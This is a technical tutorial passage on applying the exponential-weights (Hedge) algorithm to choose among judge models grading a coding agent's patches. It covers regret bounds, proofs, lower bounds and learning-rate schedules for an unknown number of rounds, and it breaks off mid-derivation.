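# Choosing among evaluators with exponential weights when the number of rounds is unknown

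## Choosing an evaluator round by round

Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, is a rule for dividing trust among several advisers when nobody knows beforehand which is best. It comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made one after another, with feedback after each. Every adviser starts with the same weight and loses some of it with each error. No matter how the errors arise, the rule's total error is guaranteed to stay close to that of the best adviser in hindsight, and the gap, averaged over all decisions, shrinks as decisions accumulate.

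People who assess AI systems face this problem in practice. They usually have more than one evaluator. An evaluator is anything that gives a verdict or score on an output, such as a judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's work), a reward model, a test suite, or a human grader. Online learning texts call evaluators "experts".

Suppose a software team runs a coding agent, a language model that edits a code repository to fix reported bugs. Each attempted fix is called a patch. For each patch, the team asks eight judge models whether it resolves the bug, then immediately merges it or sends it back based on the answer. Later the tests run, or an engineer reads the patch, and the team learns which of the eight verdicts were right. The team repeats this for 1,023 patches. The numbers are invented, but teams do use judge models this way.

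Judges are useful here because tests are often unavailable. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, point out that a repository's tests may be missing or incomplete, and that running them requires a working environment for each repository. Their judge grades a patch against a checklist for about half a cent. Human review can supply the trusted answer instead of tests. For example, *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) checked a judge against engineers' labels. Of the 83 patches the judge rejected, the engineers also found 72 unacceptable.

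It is hard to know in advance which judge to trust. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had judge models grade patches from 35 publicly released coding-agent configurations on 250 real software issues, and compared the verdicts with test results. Of the three judges that completed the work, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted a median of 65.7% of an agent's failed patches and rejected a median of 9.6% of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol was stricter, with medians of 40.0% and 22.2%. If those medians held for every agent, GPT-6 Sol would make fewer total errors on agents that resolve less than about 67% of their issues, and Gemini would make fewer on agents above that line. The 35 agents resolved between 20.0% and 77.6%, so the better judge would depend on which agent wrote the patches. The judges' error rates also varied between agents, with GPT-6 Sol accepting from 2.0% to 69.0% of an agent's failed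 patches, which makes it even harder to choose a judge in advance.

### The protocol

The team's situation has a fixed order of events. The selector is the rule that decides which evaluator to follow, or how much weight to give each. The assessed system is the coding agent. One round goes like this:

1. The selector sets a weight for each of the eight evaluators, using only what earlier rounds revealed. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
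2. The assessed system produces an output, here a patch.
3. The evaluators give their verdicts, and the selector either draws one evaluator at random according to the weights and follows it, or takes the weighted average of all eight.
4. The reference verdict arrives. This is the trusted answer, from the tests or the engineer.
5. Every evaluator receives a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how wrong it was.

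For a yes-or-no verdict, the loss is 0 if the verdict matches the reference and 1 if it does not. An evaluator that reports a probability can have a loss between 0 and 1. If it gives a patch an 80% chance of being correct and the patch fails, a natural loss is 0.8.

A single reference verdict is enough to score all eight evaluators, including the seven that the selector did not follow, because their verdicts on that patch are already recorded. Online learning texts call this full information. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts it with bandit feedback, where the player sees only the loss of the option it chose, just as a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how the others would have worked. In Seldin's analysis, bandit feedback multiplies the bound on the excess loss by the square root of the number of options, which is about 2.8 for eight evaluators.

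The team gets full information by querying every judge on every patch. At half a cent a verdict, eight judges over 1,023 patches cost about 41 dollars, excluding the cost of writing any checklists. Reference verdicts will usually be scarcer than judge verdicts. We assume for now that every round has a correct reference verdict, and discuss noisy or missing ones later.

### Regret

Write $\ell_{t,i}$ for the loss of evaluator $i$ in round $t$, and $A_t$ for the evaluator that the selector follows in that round. The horizon $T$ is the total number of rounds. The selector's regret is its own total loss minus that of the single evaluator with the smallest total:

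$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,A_t} - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,i}$$

The comparison is made in hindsight because nobody knows which evaluator attains the minimum until after the last round. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour call this quantity external regret and describe low regret as performing nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight.

This table uses three evaluators and five rounds to show how losses are tracked. In each round, the selector follows the evaluator with the smallest total loss so far, breaking ties alphabetically.

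| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Followed | Selector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | | 3 |

B is the best evaluator, with a total loss of 1, so the selector's regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The selector did no better than C, the worst of the three. If it had ignored the record and drawn each evaluator with probability one third, its expected loss would have been 2 and its regret 1.

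Regret can also be negative, because the formula compares the selector with one evaluator kept throughout rather than with the best choice in each round. A selector that happened to follow B, A, A, B, A would have lost nothing, one less than B alone.

### What low regret leaves open

A selector can have low regret and still be wrong often, because regret counts only how many more errors it makes than the best evaluator. Even zero regret doesn't make a selector accurate if all eight judges are poor. Suppose the best judge errs on 400 of the 1,023 patches and the selector errs on 430. The regret is 30, under 3% of the rounds, but the selector is wrong 42% of the time.

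It also doesn't show the team which of two assessed systems is better. An evaluator can be much better at grading single outputs than at ranking systems, or the reverse. Gerek and colleagues report both for their checklist judge. Given a patch that passed the tests and one that failed on the same task, the judge scored the passing patch higher about 83% of the time. Ranking fifteen systems by the judge's scores for their failing patches alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by share of tasks resolved (a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means identical order).

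Li shows that judges can rank agents well overall and still mislead a team choosing between two versions. All three judges put the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.79, even though they accepted many failed patches. Those errors matter more when a team compares two neighbouring versions to decide on a release. One change of configuration, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort successor, moved the test-based success rate by −0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The gain was 8.0 points under GPT-5 mini's judgments and 9.6 under GPT-6 Sol's. A selector can have low regret over all these patches and still overstate the gain in the same way, because regret sums errors regardless of which version they favour.

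A more familiar task is finding the best candidate on a fixed test set. In *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) study this task with language models as the candidates instead of evaluators. They start with a fixed pool of queries and a small annotation budget, annotate the queries that should reveal most about which model is best, and then use the winner on the rest of the pool. On some datasets, this cut the annotation needed to find the best model by more than half.

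The search for a winner differs from the protocol above because only its final choice counts, so a candidate that looks good halfway through and then drops out does no harm beyond using up annotations. Regret counts every round, including the first, because the team has already merged or returned those patches. With a fixed pool, the best candidate also stays the same, and annotation can identify it. In a stream of patches, the judge that leads after 200 rounds may trail after 1,000, and a selector can have low regret without ever identifying a winner. The search may well be the better choice for a team that can collect reference verdicts before deployment and expects similar outputs afterwards.

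### Why the selector cannot simply follow one evaluator

The obvious rule, shown in the table, is to follow the evaluator with the best record. It works well when each evaluator's losses come from a fixed distribution, independently from round to round. According to an exercise in Seldin, the rule's expected excess loss over the evaluator with the lowest average loss then stays below a bound that does not grow with the number of rounds.

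Without that assumption, the rule can fail completely, and so can any other deterministic rule for choosing one evaluator per round. Anyone who knows the rule can work out which evaluator will be chosen in round 1 and assign that evaluator a loss of 1 and the other seven a loss of 0. Those losses determine the choice in round 2, so the same step can be repeated and the selector has a loss of 1 in every round. The whole sequence of losses can be written down before round 1, without observing the selector's choices.

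After 1,023 rounds, the selector has lost 1,023. The eight evaluators together have also lost 1,023, one in each round. Their average loss is 127.875, and each evaluator's loss is a whole number, so the best evaluator has lost at most 127 and the regret is at least 896. Hoefer's lecture slides, *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, give the general theorem that for $N$ options and any deterministic algorithm, there is a sequence of $T$ rounds on which the algorithm loses $T$ and the best option loses at most $T/N$, rounded down.

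In the bad sequence for the rule that follows the best record, the selector follows judge 1, which errs, then judge 2, which errs, and so on through judge 8, after which all eight have one error each and the cycle starts again. The cycle completes 127 times in 1,016 rounds, and the last seven rounds add one more error to each of the first seven judges, leaving judge 8 with the best record at 127 errors. Each time the selector errs, the judge it followed drops out of the group tied for the best record, so at most eight such errors can pass before the best record itself worsens by one. Hoefer derives from this an upper bound on the selector's errors of $N$ times the best evaluator's loss plus $N-1$, which in the example is 8 × 127 + 7 = 1,023, exactly the number the selector makes in this sequence.

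A majority vote would have been right in every one of those rounds, since seven of the eight judges were, but it can be wrong in every round of another sequence. If four judges accept every patch, the other four reject every patch, and the reference verdict is always the opposite of the combined decision, then any deterministic rule for combining the eight verdicts into a yes or no is wrong in all 1,023 rounds. One of the two camps is right in each round, so the judges in the better camp err at most 511 times.

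Choosing the judge at random removes the problem, provided the losses are fixed before the draw. A selector that draws each of the eight judges with equal probability errs with probability 1/8 in every round of the sequence on which the rule above failed. Its expected total loss is 127.875, compared with 127 for the best judge, so its expected regret is 0.875.

Averaging the verdicts has the same effect without randomness. Suppose the selector reports their weighted average as a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from a reference verdict of 0 or 1. That loss equals the weighted average of the evaluators' losses, which is also the expected loss of a random draw, so one calculation covers both methods. However, a team that must either merge or reject a patch can't act on a fractional verdict, and rounding the average to the nearer verdict gives the same result as the deterministic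 vote.

Equal weights can perform badly. If one judge is always right and the other seven are always wrong, the equal-weight selector loses seven eighths of the rounds in expectation, about 895, while the best judge loses none. The weights have to shift towards evaluators with good records, but gradually enough that an adversary choosing the losses cannot exploit the shifts. Exponential weights does this, but how fast its weights should shift depends on the number of rounds, $T$. A team that grades patches as they come in rarely knows $T$, because the project may end after a hundred patches or run to ten thousand.

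The other difficulty is in step 2 of the protocol. The regret formula compares evaluators on a fixed set of outputs, but those outputs come from the system being assessed. If that system responds to its evaluators, it might have produced different outputs had the selector followed a different evaluator.

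## Exponential weights and its guarantee when the number of rounds is known

Exponential weights computes each evaluator's weight from its total loss so far. Let $L_{t,i}$ be the total loss of evaluator $i$ after $t$ rounds, with $L_{0,i} = 0$, and let $N$ be the number of evaluators. Before round $t$ the selector computes a raw weight $w_{t,i}$ for every evaluator, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1:

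$$w_{t,i} = e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{t,j}}$$

The learning rate $\eta > 0$ sets how sharply a loss reduces a weight. The selector either follows evaluator $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$ or averages all the verdicts with the $p_{t,i}$ as coefficients. When the losses arrive, it multiplies each raw weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$. A loss of 0 leaves the raw weight unchanged, and a loss of 1 multiplies it by $e^{-\eta}$. The probabilities depend only on differences between the evaluators' records, so a patch that all eight judges get wrong doesn't change them.

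### Three rounds by hand

With $\eta = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, each error by evaluator A, B or C from the earlier table halves that evaluator's raw weight.

| Round | Raw weights (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Who errs | Selector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | A | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | B and C | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | C | 0.333 |
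| After 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | | |

The selector's expected loss over the three rounds is 1.467. A and B have each lost 1, so the expected regret is 0.467. The rule that follows the best record had already lost 2. In round 2, B and C both erred just after the selector had moved weight to them from A, so its expected loss in that round was 0.8 instead of the 0.667 it would have been with equal weights.

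Halving a weight after each error is far too drastic for 1,023 rounds. The learning rate derived below for the running example is about 0.1275, so each error cuts a judge's raw weight by 12%. A judge ten errors behind the leader still has 28% of the leader's weight, and a judge fifty errors behind has less than 0.2%.

### Where the rule comes from

An older and simpler rule, the halving algorithm, works when one evaluator is perfect but nobody knows which. As *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes it, the algorithm takes a majority vote and, after each mistaken vote, discards every evaluator that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining evaluators, so with eight evaluators the vote errs at most three times. If every evaluator sometimes errs, however, halving can discard them all. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority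 algorithm instead cuts a mistaken evaluator's weight by a fixed factor, and their randomized version draws an evaluator according to the weights.

Vovk published his work on aggregating strategies in 1990. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, credit him with an algorithm that has the same general bound as theirs. He gave an implicit formula for the best value of its parameter, and they gave an explicit one. Their algorithm still handled only yes-or-no outcomes. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, removed that restriction and named the resulting algorithm Hedge, which needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each option. Hedge multiplies a weight by $\beta^{\ell}$ for some $\beta$ below 1, which is the formula above with $\beta = e^{-\eta}$.

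### The proof

The proof tracks the sum of the raw weights,

$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_{t,i}},$$

which starts at $W_0 = N$ and never rises. When the selector's expected loss in a round is high, evaluators with a lot of weight have just erred, and the sum drops sharply. But the sum can never drop below the raw weight of the best evaluator. The selector therefore can't lose much more than the best evaluator does, and the proof makes "much more" precise by bounding $\ln(W_T/W_0)$ from both sides.

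Start with the lower bound. Let $L^*_T$ be the smallest total loss of any evaluator after $T$ rounds. All the terms in $W_T$ are positive, so the sum is at least as large as the best evaluator's term alone:

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\ge\; \ln \frac{e^{-\eta L^*_T}}{N} \;=\; -\eta L^*_T - \ln N$$

For the upper bound, look at one round. Dividing $W_t$ by $W_{t-1}$ gives an average over the selector's own probabilities:

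$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$$

Let $X$ be the loss of an evaluator drawn with these probabilities. The right-hand side is the expected value of $e^{-\eta X}$, and the mean of $X$ is the selector's expected loss in the round, $\hat\ell_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\ell_{t,i}$. Hoeffding's lemma states that for any random $X$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta X}\right] \;\le\; -\eta\, \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

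The 8 comes from a Taylor expansion of the left-hand side in $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$, the left-hand side is 0 and its slope is $-\mathbb{E}[X]$. Its second derivative is the variance of $X$ after reweighting the outcomes by $e^{-\eta X}$. Because $X$ lies between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4, the value reached when $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. By Taylor's theorem, the left-hand side therefore exceeds $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ by at most $\frac{\eta^2}{2} \times \frac14 = \frac{\eta^2}{8}$.

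Apply the lemma in every round and add up. With $\hat L_T = \sum_t \hat\ell_t$ for the selector's total expected loss,

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\le\; -\eta \hat L_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}$$

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so $-\eta L^*_T - \ln N \le -\eta \hat L_T + \eta^2 T/8$. Rearranging and dividing by $\eta$ gives the guarantee:

$$\hat L_T - L^*_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

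We can check the bounds against the three rounds worked by hand. The sum of the raw weights fell from 3 to 1.25, and $\ln(1.25/3) = -0.875$. This lies between the lower bound, $\ln(0.5/3) = -1.792$, and the upper bound, $-0.836$. The guaranteed bound on regret for those rounds is 1.845, and the actual regret was 0.467.

The proof assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1. They need not come from any distribution, and Freund and Schapire allow an adversary to see the current weights before choosing the losses. The adversary must not see which evaluator the selector has drawn in that round, because it could then make every drawn evaluator err. An assessed system that responds to its evaluators poses a separate difficulty.

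### What the two terms pay for

The term $(\ln N)/\eta$ comes from starting without knowing which evaluators are good. A higher learning rate makes this term smaller because it moves weight to the better evaluators sooner. The term $\eta T/8$ comes from reacting to noise. An evaluator that erred in the last round may well be right in the next, but a high learning rate takes weight away from it anyway. Each round adds at most $\eta/8$, and a round adds nothing when all the evaluators have the same loss, because the variance in Hoeffding's lemma is then zero.

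Two sequences from the previous section show these sources of regret almost separately. When one judge is always right and the other seven are always wrong, equal weights lose about 895 of the 1,023 rounds. Exponential weights with $\eta \approx 0.1275$ loses about 16.7 in expectation, close to $(\ln 8)/\eta \approx 16.3$, and nearly all of that loss comes in the first few dozen rounds. When the judges take turns to err, each error shifts weight slightly towards the judges that are about to err. The selector then loses about 135.1 in expectation, against 127 for the best judge. Its regret of 8.1 is higher than the 0.875 of equal weights but far lower than the 896 of the rule that followed the best record.

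Setting the derivative of the bound to zero, $-(\ln N)/\eta^2 + T/8 = 0$, gives the best learning rate and the guarantee that comes with it:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}, \qquad \hat L_T - L^*_T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For 8 evaluators and 1,023 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.1275 and the bound is about 32.6, or 0.032 per round. If the best evaluator errs on 400 patches, the selector errs on at most about 433 in expectation. The next table shows how the bound depends on the learning rate.

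| $\eta$ | $(\ln N)/\eta$ | $\eta T/8$ | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 207.9 | 1.3 | 209.2 |
| 0.064 | 32.6 | 8.2 | 40.8 |
| 0.1275 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| 0.255 | 8.2 | 32.6 | 40.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 127.9 | 130.0 |

The bound is fairly flat near its minimum. Doubling or halving the optimal learning rate raises it by a quarter. At a rate of 0.01, the weights adapt so slowly that the bound is over 200, and at a rate of 1, a handful of recent errors determines almost all of the weighting.

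The bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound per round takes four times as many patches. The team would need about 10,400 patches to guarantee a regret of at most one error per hundred patches.

Earlier analyses of the same rule gave bounds with larger constants. Freund and Schapire's bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln N} + \ln N$, or 67.3 in the example, with a learning rate about half the one above. Seldin first proves a bound of $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$, or 65.2, from the inequality $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2/2$ for negative $x$. Hoeffding's lemma halves this bound, a step Seldin leaves as an exercise.

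The older form is still useful when the team can promise before round 1 that the best judge's total loss will be at most $\tilde L$. Freund and Schapire's choice of $\beta$ then guarantees a regret of at most $\sqrt{2 \tilde L \ln N} + \ln N$. If the best judge makes at most 50 errors, this bound is 16.5. It is the smaller of the two bounds whenever $\tilde L$ is below about 224, or 22% of the patches.

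### More evaluators, favoured evaluators and near-copies

The bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of evaluators. With 800 evaluators instead of 8, it rises from 32.6 to 58.5, or 0.057 a round. The larger pool gives a better guarantee if its best member makes at least 26 fewer errors than the best of the original eight, but the cost of verdicts grows a hundredfold, to about 4,100 dollars.

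The selector doesn't have to start with equal weights either. Freund and Schapire let the initial weights be any probabilities, which act as a prior over the options. In the proof, the best evaluator's initial weight replaces $1/N$, so the regret against an evaluator $i$ with initial weight $p_{1,i}$ is at most $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{p_{1,i}} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$. If the team gives half of the initial weight to a judge it has used before, splits the rest equally among the other seven, and keeps the same learning rate, the bound against the favoured judge falls to 21.7 and the bound against each of the others rises to 37.0. Favouring a bad judge adds little to the regret here, because the judge's extra weight shrinks exponentially fast.

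Near-copies are harmless for a similar reason. A pool of eight judges may well contain four versions of the same model. If each of the four has a total loss of at most $L$, the final sum of raw weights is at least $4e^{-\eta L}$, so $\ln 8$ in the bound becomes $\ln 2$ and the selector's expected loss exceeds $L$ by at most 21.7. Freund and Schapire prove this for any group of options. However, four near-copies are less likely than four different judges to include one that does well where the others fail.

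### Why no rule can do much better

Suppose each of the eight judges errs with probability 1/2, independently across judges and patches. No selector can predict these errors, so whatever weights it uses, its expected loss is 1/2 in each round and 511.5 over the 1,023 rounds. The best judge in hindsight does better only because it is the luckiest of the eight.

To calculate by how much, replace each loss $\ell$ by $1 - 2\ell$, which is $+1$ for a correct verdict and $-1$ for an error. *Dying Experts* (2019) uses the same substitution. Let $Z_i$ be the sum of these numbers for evaluator $i$. Its total loss is $(T - Z_i)/2$, so the expected regret of any selector is

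$$\frac{T}{2} - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \frac{T - Z_i}{2}\right] = \frac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i Z_i\right]$$

The expected maximum of $N$ such random sums is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, and half of that is $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, the same expression as in the upper bound. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, state that the ratio of the expected maximum to $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$ tends to 1 if the number of rounds goes to infinity first and the number of evaluators afterwards. Seldin's textbook prints the limits in the opposite order, and the claim fails in that order. If $T$ is fixed and the number of evaluators keeps growing, one of them would eventually get every flip right, so the regret would stop growing at $T/2$ while the formula kept rising.

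If regret averages a certain amount over random losses, at least one sequence of losses produces at least that much. Randomizing the choice of evaluator doesn't help the selector. *Selectivity Estimation for Linear Queries via Online Learning* (2026) shows this with Yao's principle, by which a lower bound that holds for every deterministic rule against random losses also holds for the worst-case expected regret of every randomized rule. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues likewise use coin-flipping experts for yes-or-no outcomes. They show that the best achievable guarantee is $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ up to a factor that tends to 1 as $N$ and $T$ grow. They also construct a strategy that is exactly optimal for any $N$ and $T$, but it requires too much computation to be practical in general.

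For eight evaluators and 1,023 patches, the best possible guarantee on worst-case expected regret lies between about 22.8 and exponential weights' guarantee of 32.6. If we approximate the error counts with a normal distribution, the luckiest of eight evaluators that flip coins makes about 22.8 fewer errors than the average, so every selector has a worst-case expected regret of at least about that much. For 800 evaluators, the same approximation gives a lower bound of about 51, which is much closer to the guarantee of 58.5. Orabona and Pal also give an explicit lower bound for finite numbers of evaluators and rounds. It has the right constant in the limit, but for eight evaluators and 1,023 rounds it is negative and therefore uninformative.

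The coin-flip case also helps interpret the 32.6. All the judges in that case are equally useless, so the selector's regret comes entirely from one judge's lucky streak. The team would gain nothing by switching to that judge for the next thousand patches.

Better rules than exponential weights can exist when the options have a structure that the selector can exploit. Suppose the team wants to choose a panel of $m$ judges out of $d$, and the panel's loss is the average of its members' losses. The team could treat each possible panel as one evaluator and run exponential weights over all of them. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the loss of a combination is the sum of the losses of its parts, exponential weights is always within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the best possible regret, and that for $m$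 between $\log d$ and $\sqrt d$ it is worse by that factor. With 100 judges, this range covers panels of seven to ten. For choosing a single evaluator from a list, the coin-flip argument rules out such a gap.

### Drawing one evaluator or averaging them all

The proof bounds $\hat L_T$, the sum of the weighted averages of the evaluators' losses. Its relation to the team's actual losses depends on how the selector uses its weights.

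If the selector draws one judge per patch, $\hat L_T$ is its expected number of errors, and the bound of 32.6 holds in expectation over the draws. The regret in a single run can be higher or lower. When the losses do not depend on the draws, the standard deviation of the number of errors is at most $\sqrt{T}/2$, or 16. This is about half the bound, so a regret of 45 after one project gives a team no reason to suspect a mistake in the code. Drawing also lets the team merge or reject a patch once the drawn judge has answered, and query the other seven later.

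If the selector averages the verdicts, there is no random draw, and the guarantee can hold for every run. This requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Suppose two judges have equal weight, and one gives a good patch a 90% chance of being correct while the other gives it 30%, so the average is 60%. If the loss is the distance from the reference verdict, the judges' losses are 0.1 and 0.7, and the loss of the average is 0.4, which equals their mean. If the loss is the squared distance, the judges' losses are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25, and the loss of the average is only 0.16. In both cases the selector's loss is at most the weighted average of the judges' losses, which is the quantity the proof bounds.

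An average does not directly give a yes-or-no decision. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues interpret the distance $|p - y|$ as the probability of error for someone who answers yes with probability $p$ when the true answer is $y$. A team whose average is 0.6 can therefore merge with probability 0.6, which has the same chance of error as drawing a judge and following its yes-or-no verdict.

Rounding 0.6 up to a yes is a different rule with a weaker guarantee. When the rounded verdict is wrong, the weighted average loss in that round is at least 1/2, so the number of errors is at most twice $\hat L_T$. If the best judge errs on 400 patches, rounding guarantees at most 865 errors, while drawing guarantees at most 433 in expectation. The earlier example of two opposed camps of judges shows why no deterministic rule can avoid the factor of two. Rounding can still beat drawing on other data, such as when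 the judges take turns to err.

Freund and Schapire note that the general bound can be improved for losses of a special form. Averaging does much better than that bound for squared distance, for example. For a reference verdict $y$ of 0 or 1, the function $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ is concave in $x$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 1/2$, the ratio $W_t/W_{t-1}$ is therefore at most $e^{-\hat\ell_t/2}$, where $\hat\ell_t$ is now the squared loss of the averaged report. This removes the $\eta^2/8$ term from Hoeffding's lemma, and with it the added regret from reacting to noise. The regret is then at most $2\ln N$ after any number of rounds, or about 4.2 for eight evaluators.

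A team that only wants well-calibrated probabilities from its judges could therefore fix $\eta = 1/2$ without knowing $T$. This does not work if the team has to merge or reject each patch, because coin-flipping judges force regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on yes-or-no decisions, and the learning rate that attains this order depends on $T$.

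## Methods that work without knowing the number of rounds

A team that doesn't know how many patches it will grade can guess a number $T'$ and keep the learning rate $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N/T'}$ throughout. The bound $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta T/8$ holds for every rate and every number of rounds, so it also covers a bad guess. With the guessed rate it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{T' \ln N}{8}} + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{8T'}} \;=\; \frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{T'}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{T'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

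The last square root is the bound for a known horizon, and the factor in front of it is how much a wrong guess multiplies that bound. A correct guess makes the factor 1, and a guess ten times too low raises the bound exactly as much as one ten times too high. In the running example, a guess of 100 rounds gives a rate of 0.408 and raises the bound from 32.6 to 57.3. A guess of 10,000 gives a rate of 0.041 and a bound of 56.2. Both guesses are off by about a factor of ten, and each raises the bound by roughly three quarters.

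If the run continues far past the guess, a fixed rate gives a loose bound. The term $\eta T/8$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound per round never falls below $\eta/8$. For a guess of 100 rounds, that minimum is 5.1 errors per hundred patches. After 10,000 patches the bound is 515, compared with 102 for a rate chosen for 10,000.

These extra errors can occur. Suppose four judges accept every patch, four reject every patch, and good and bad patches alternate. Before each odd round, both groups have made the same number of errors, so the selector errs with probability 1/2. In each even round, the group that was right in the previous round has more weight but is now wrong, so the selector's expected loss is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which exceeds 1/2 by about $\eta/4$. At a rate of 0.408, its regret after 10,000 patches is 503, which is close to the bound.

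The same pattern appears with less adversarial data. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, simulated a selector that averages the probability reports of five models. After each round, the selector multiplies each model's weight by $e^{\eta c}$, where $c$ is the amount by which that model's report improved the average. The table gives the regret against the best fixed weighting, over ten random seeds, for six values of $\eta$, each held constant during a run.

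| Learning rate | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 5.43 | 9.73 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 3.48 | 2.39 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.79 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 5.04 | 10.83 |
| $\sqrt{\ln 5/T}$ | 1.01 | 3.19 | 3.76 |

The best rate is 0.5 for 100 rounds and 0.1 for the longer runs. At the two extreme rates, running ten times as many rounds multiplies the regret by about eight and fourteen, respectively. The rate in the last row, which Wang takes from theory, is not the best at any of the three lengths. The rate derived in the previous section is $\sqrt 8$ times as large, or 0.36, 0.16 and 0.11 for the three lengths, which is close to the best rates in the table. That agreement may be partly luck, since there are only ten seeds and Wang's update uses contributions to the average instead of losses. Even the worst rate has a regret of only 10.8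 after 1,000 rounds, while the worst-case bound for five evaluators at the ideal rate is 28.4.

### Restarting with longer and longer guesses

The doubling trick replaces a single guess at the number of rounds with a series of guesses. The selector runs exponential weights for one round, then discards all records and starts again for 2 rounds, then for 4, 8 and so on. In each stretch, or epoch, it uses the learning rate that suits the epoch's length. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) presents the trick as a general conversion that takes any rule that needs to know $T$ and any growing sequence of horizons, even if they don't double. One rule for bandit feedback uses the horizons $2^{2^i}$, which are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on.

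To bound the regret of the whole run, add up the bounds for the epochs. This works because the judge that is best overall can't do better within an epoch than the best judge of that epoch. The epochs of length 1, 2, 4, up to 512 fill exactly 1,023 rounds, so the sum is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}}\;\sum_{m=0}^{9} 2^{m/2} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}}\;\cdot\;\frac{2^5 - 1}{\sqrt2 - 1} \;\approx\; 1.02 \times 74.8 \;\approx\; 76.3$$

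This is 2.34 times the bound for a known horizon. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a factor of $\sqrt2/(\sqrt2-1)$, or 3.41, that holds whenever the run stops. This factor is larger because it includes the full bound for the last epoch, even if that epoch has only just begun. If we count only the rounds the selector has played, the factor for long runs is at most about 2.9, and it is highest shortly after a restart.

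At 1,023 rounds, a guess of 100 or 10,000 therefore gives a better bound than the doubling trick does. The guess would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty before the trick gave the better bound. Although the trick's bound is higher here, it protects the team at every length, including lengths the team would never have guessed.

The restarts are hard to defend in practice. At round 512, the selector discards all 511 reference verdicts it has on each judge and resets every judge's weight to 1/8. Luo and Schapire (2013), in *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon*, call the trick "aesthetically inelegant" and wasteful for this reason.

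### Letting the learning rate fall

The selector can instead keep its records and lower the rate a little in every round:

$$\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{t}}, \qquad w_{t,i} = e^{-\eta_t L_{t-1,i}}$$

In the running example the rate is 2.88 in round 1, 0.29 in round 100 and 0.09 in round 1,023. The current rate applies to a judge's entire record, so the selector has to recompute the weights from the total losses in every round instead of multiplying the old weights by $e^{-\eta_t \ell_{t,i}}$. A judge ten errors behind the leader has 6% of the leader's weight in round 100 and 41% in round 1,023. The larger weight is sensible because a difference of ten errors after a thousand patches could easily be chance.

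The earlier proof needs one change, since consecutive rounds now use different rates. For any rate $\eta$, define

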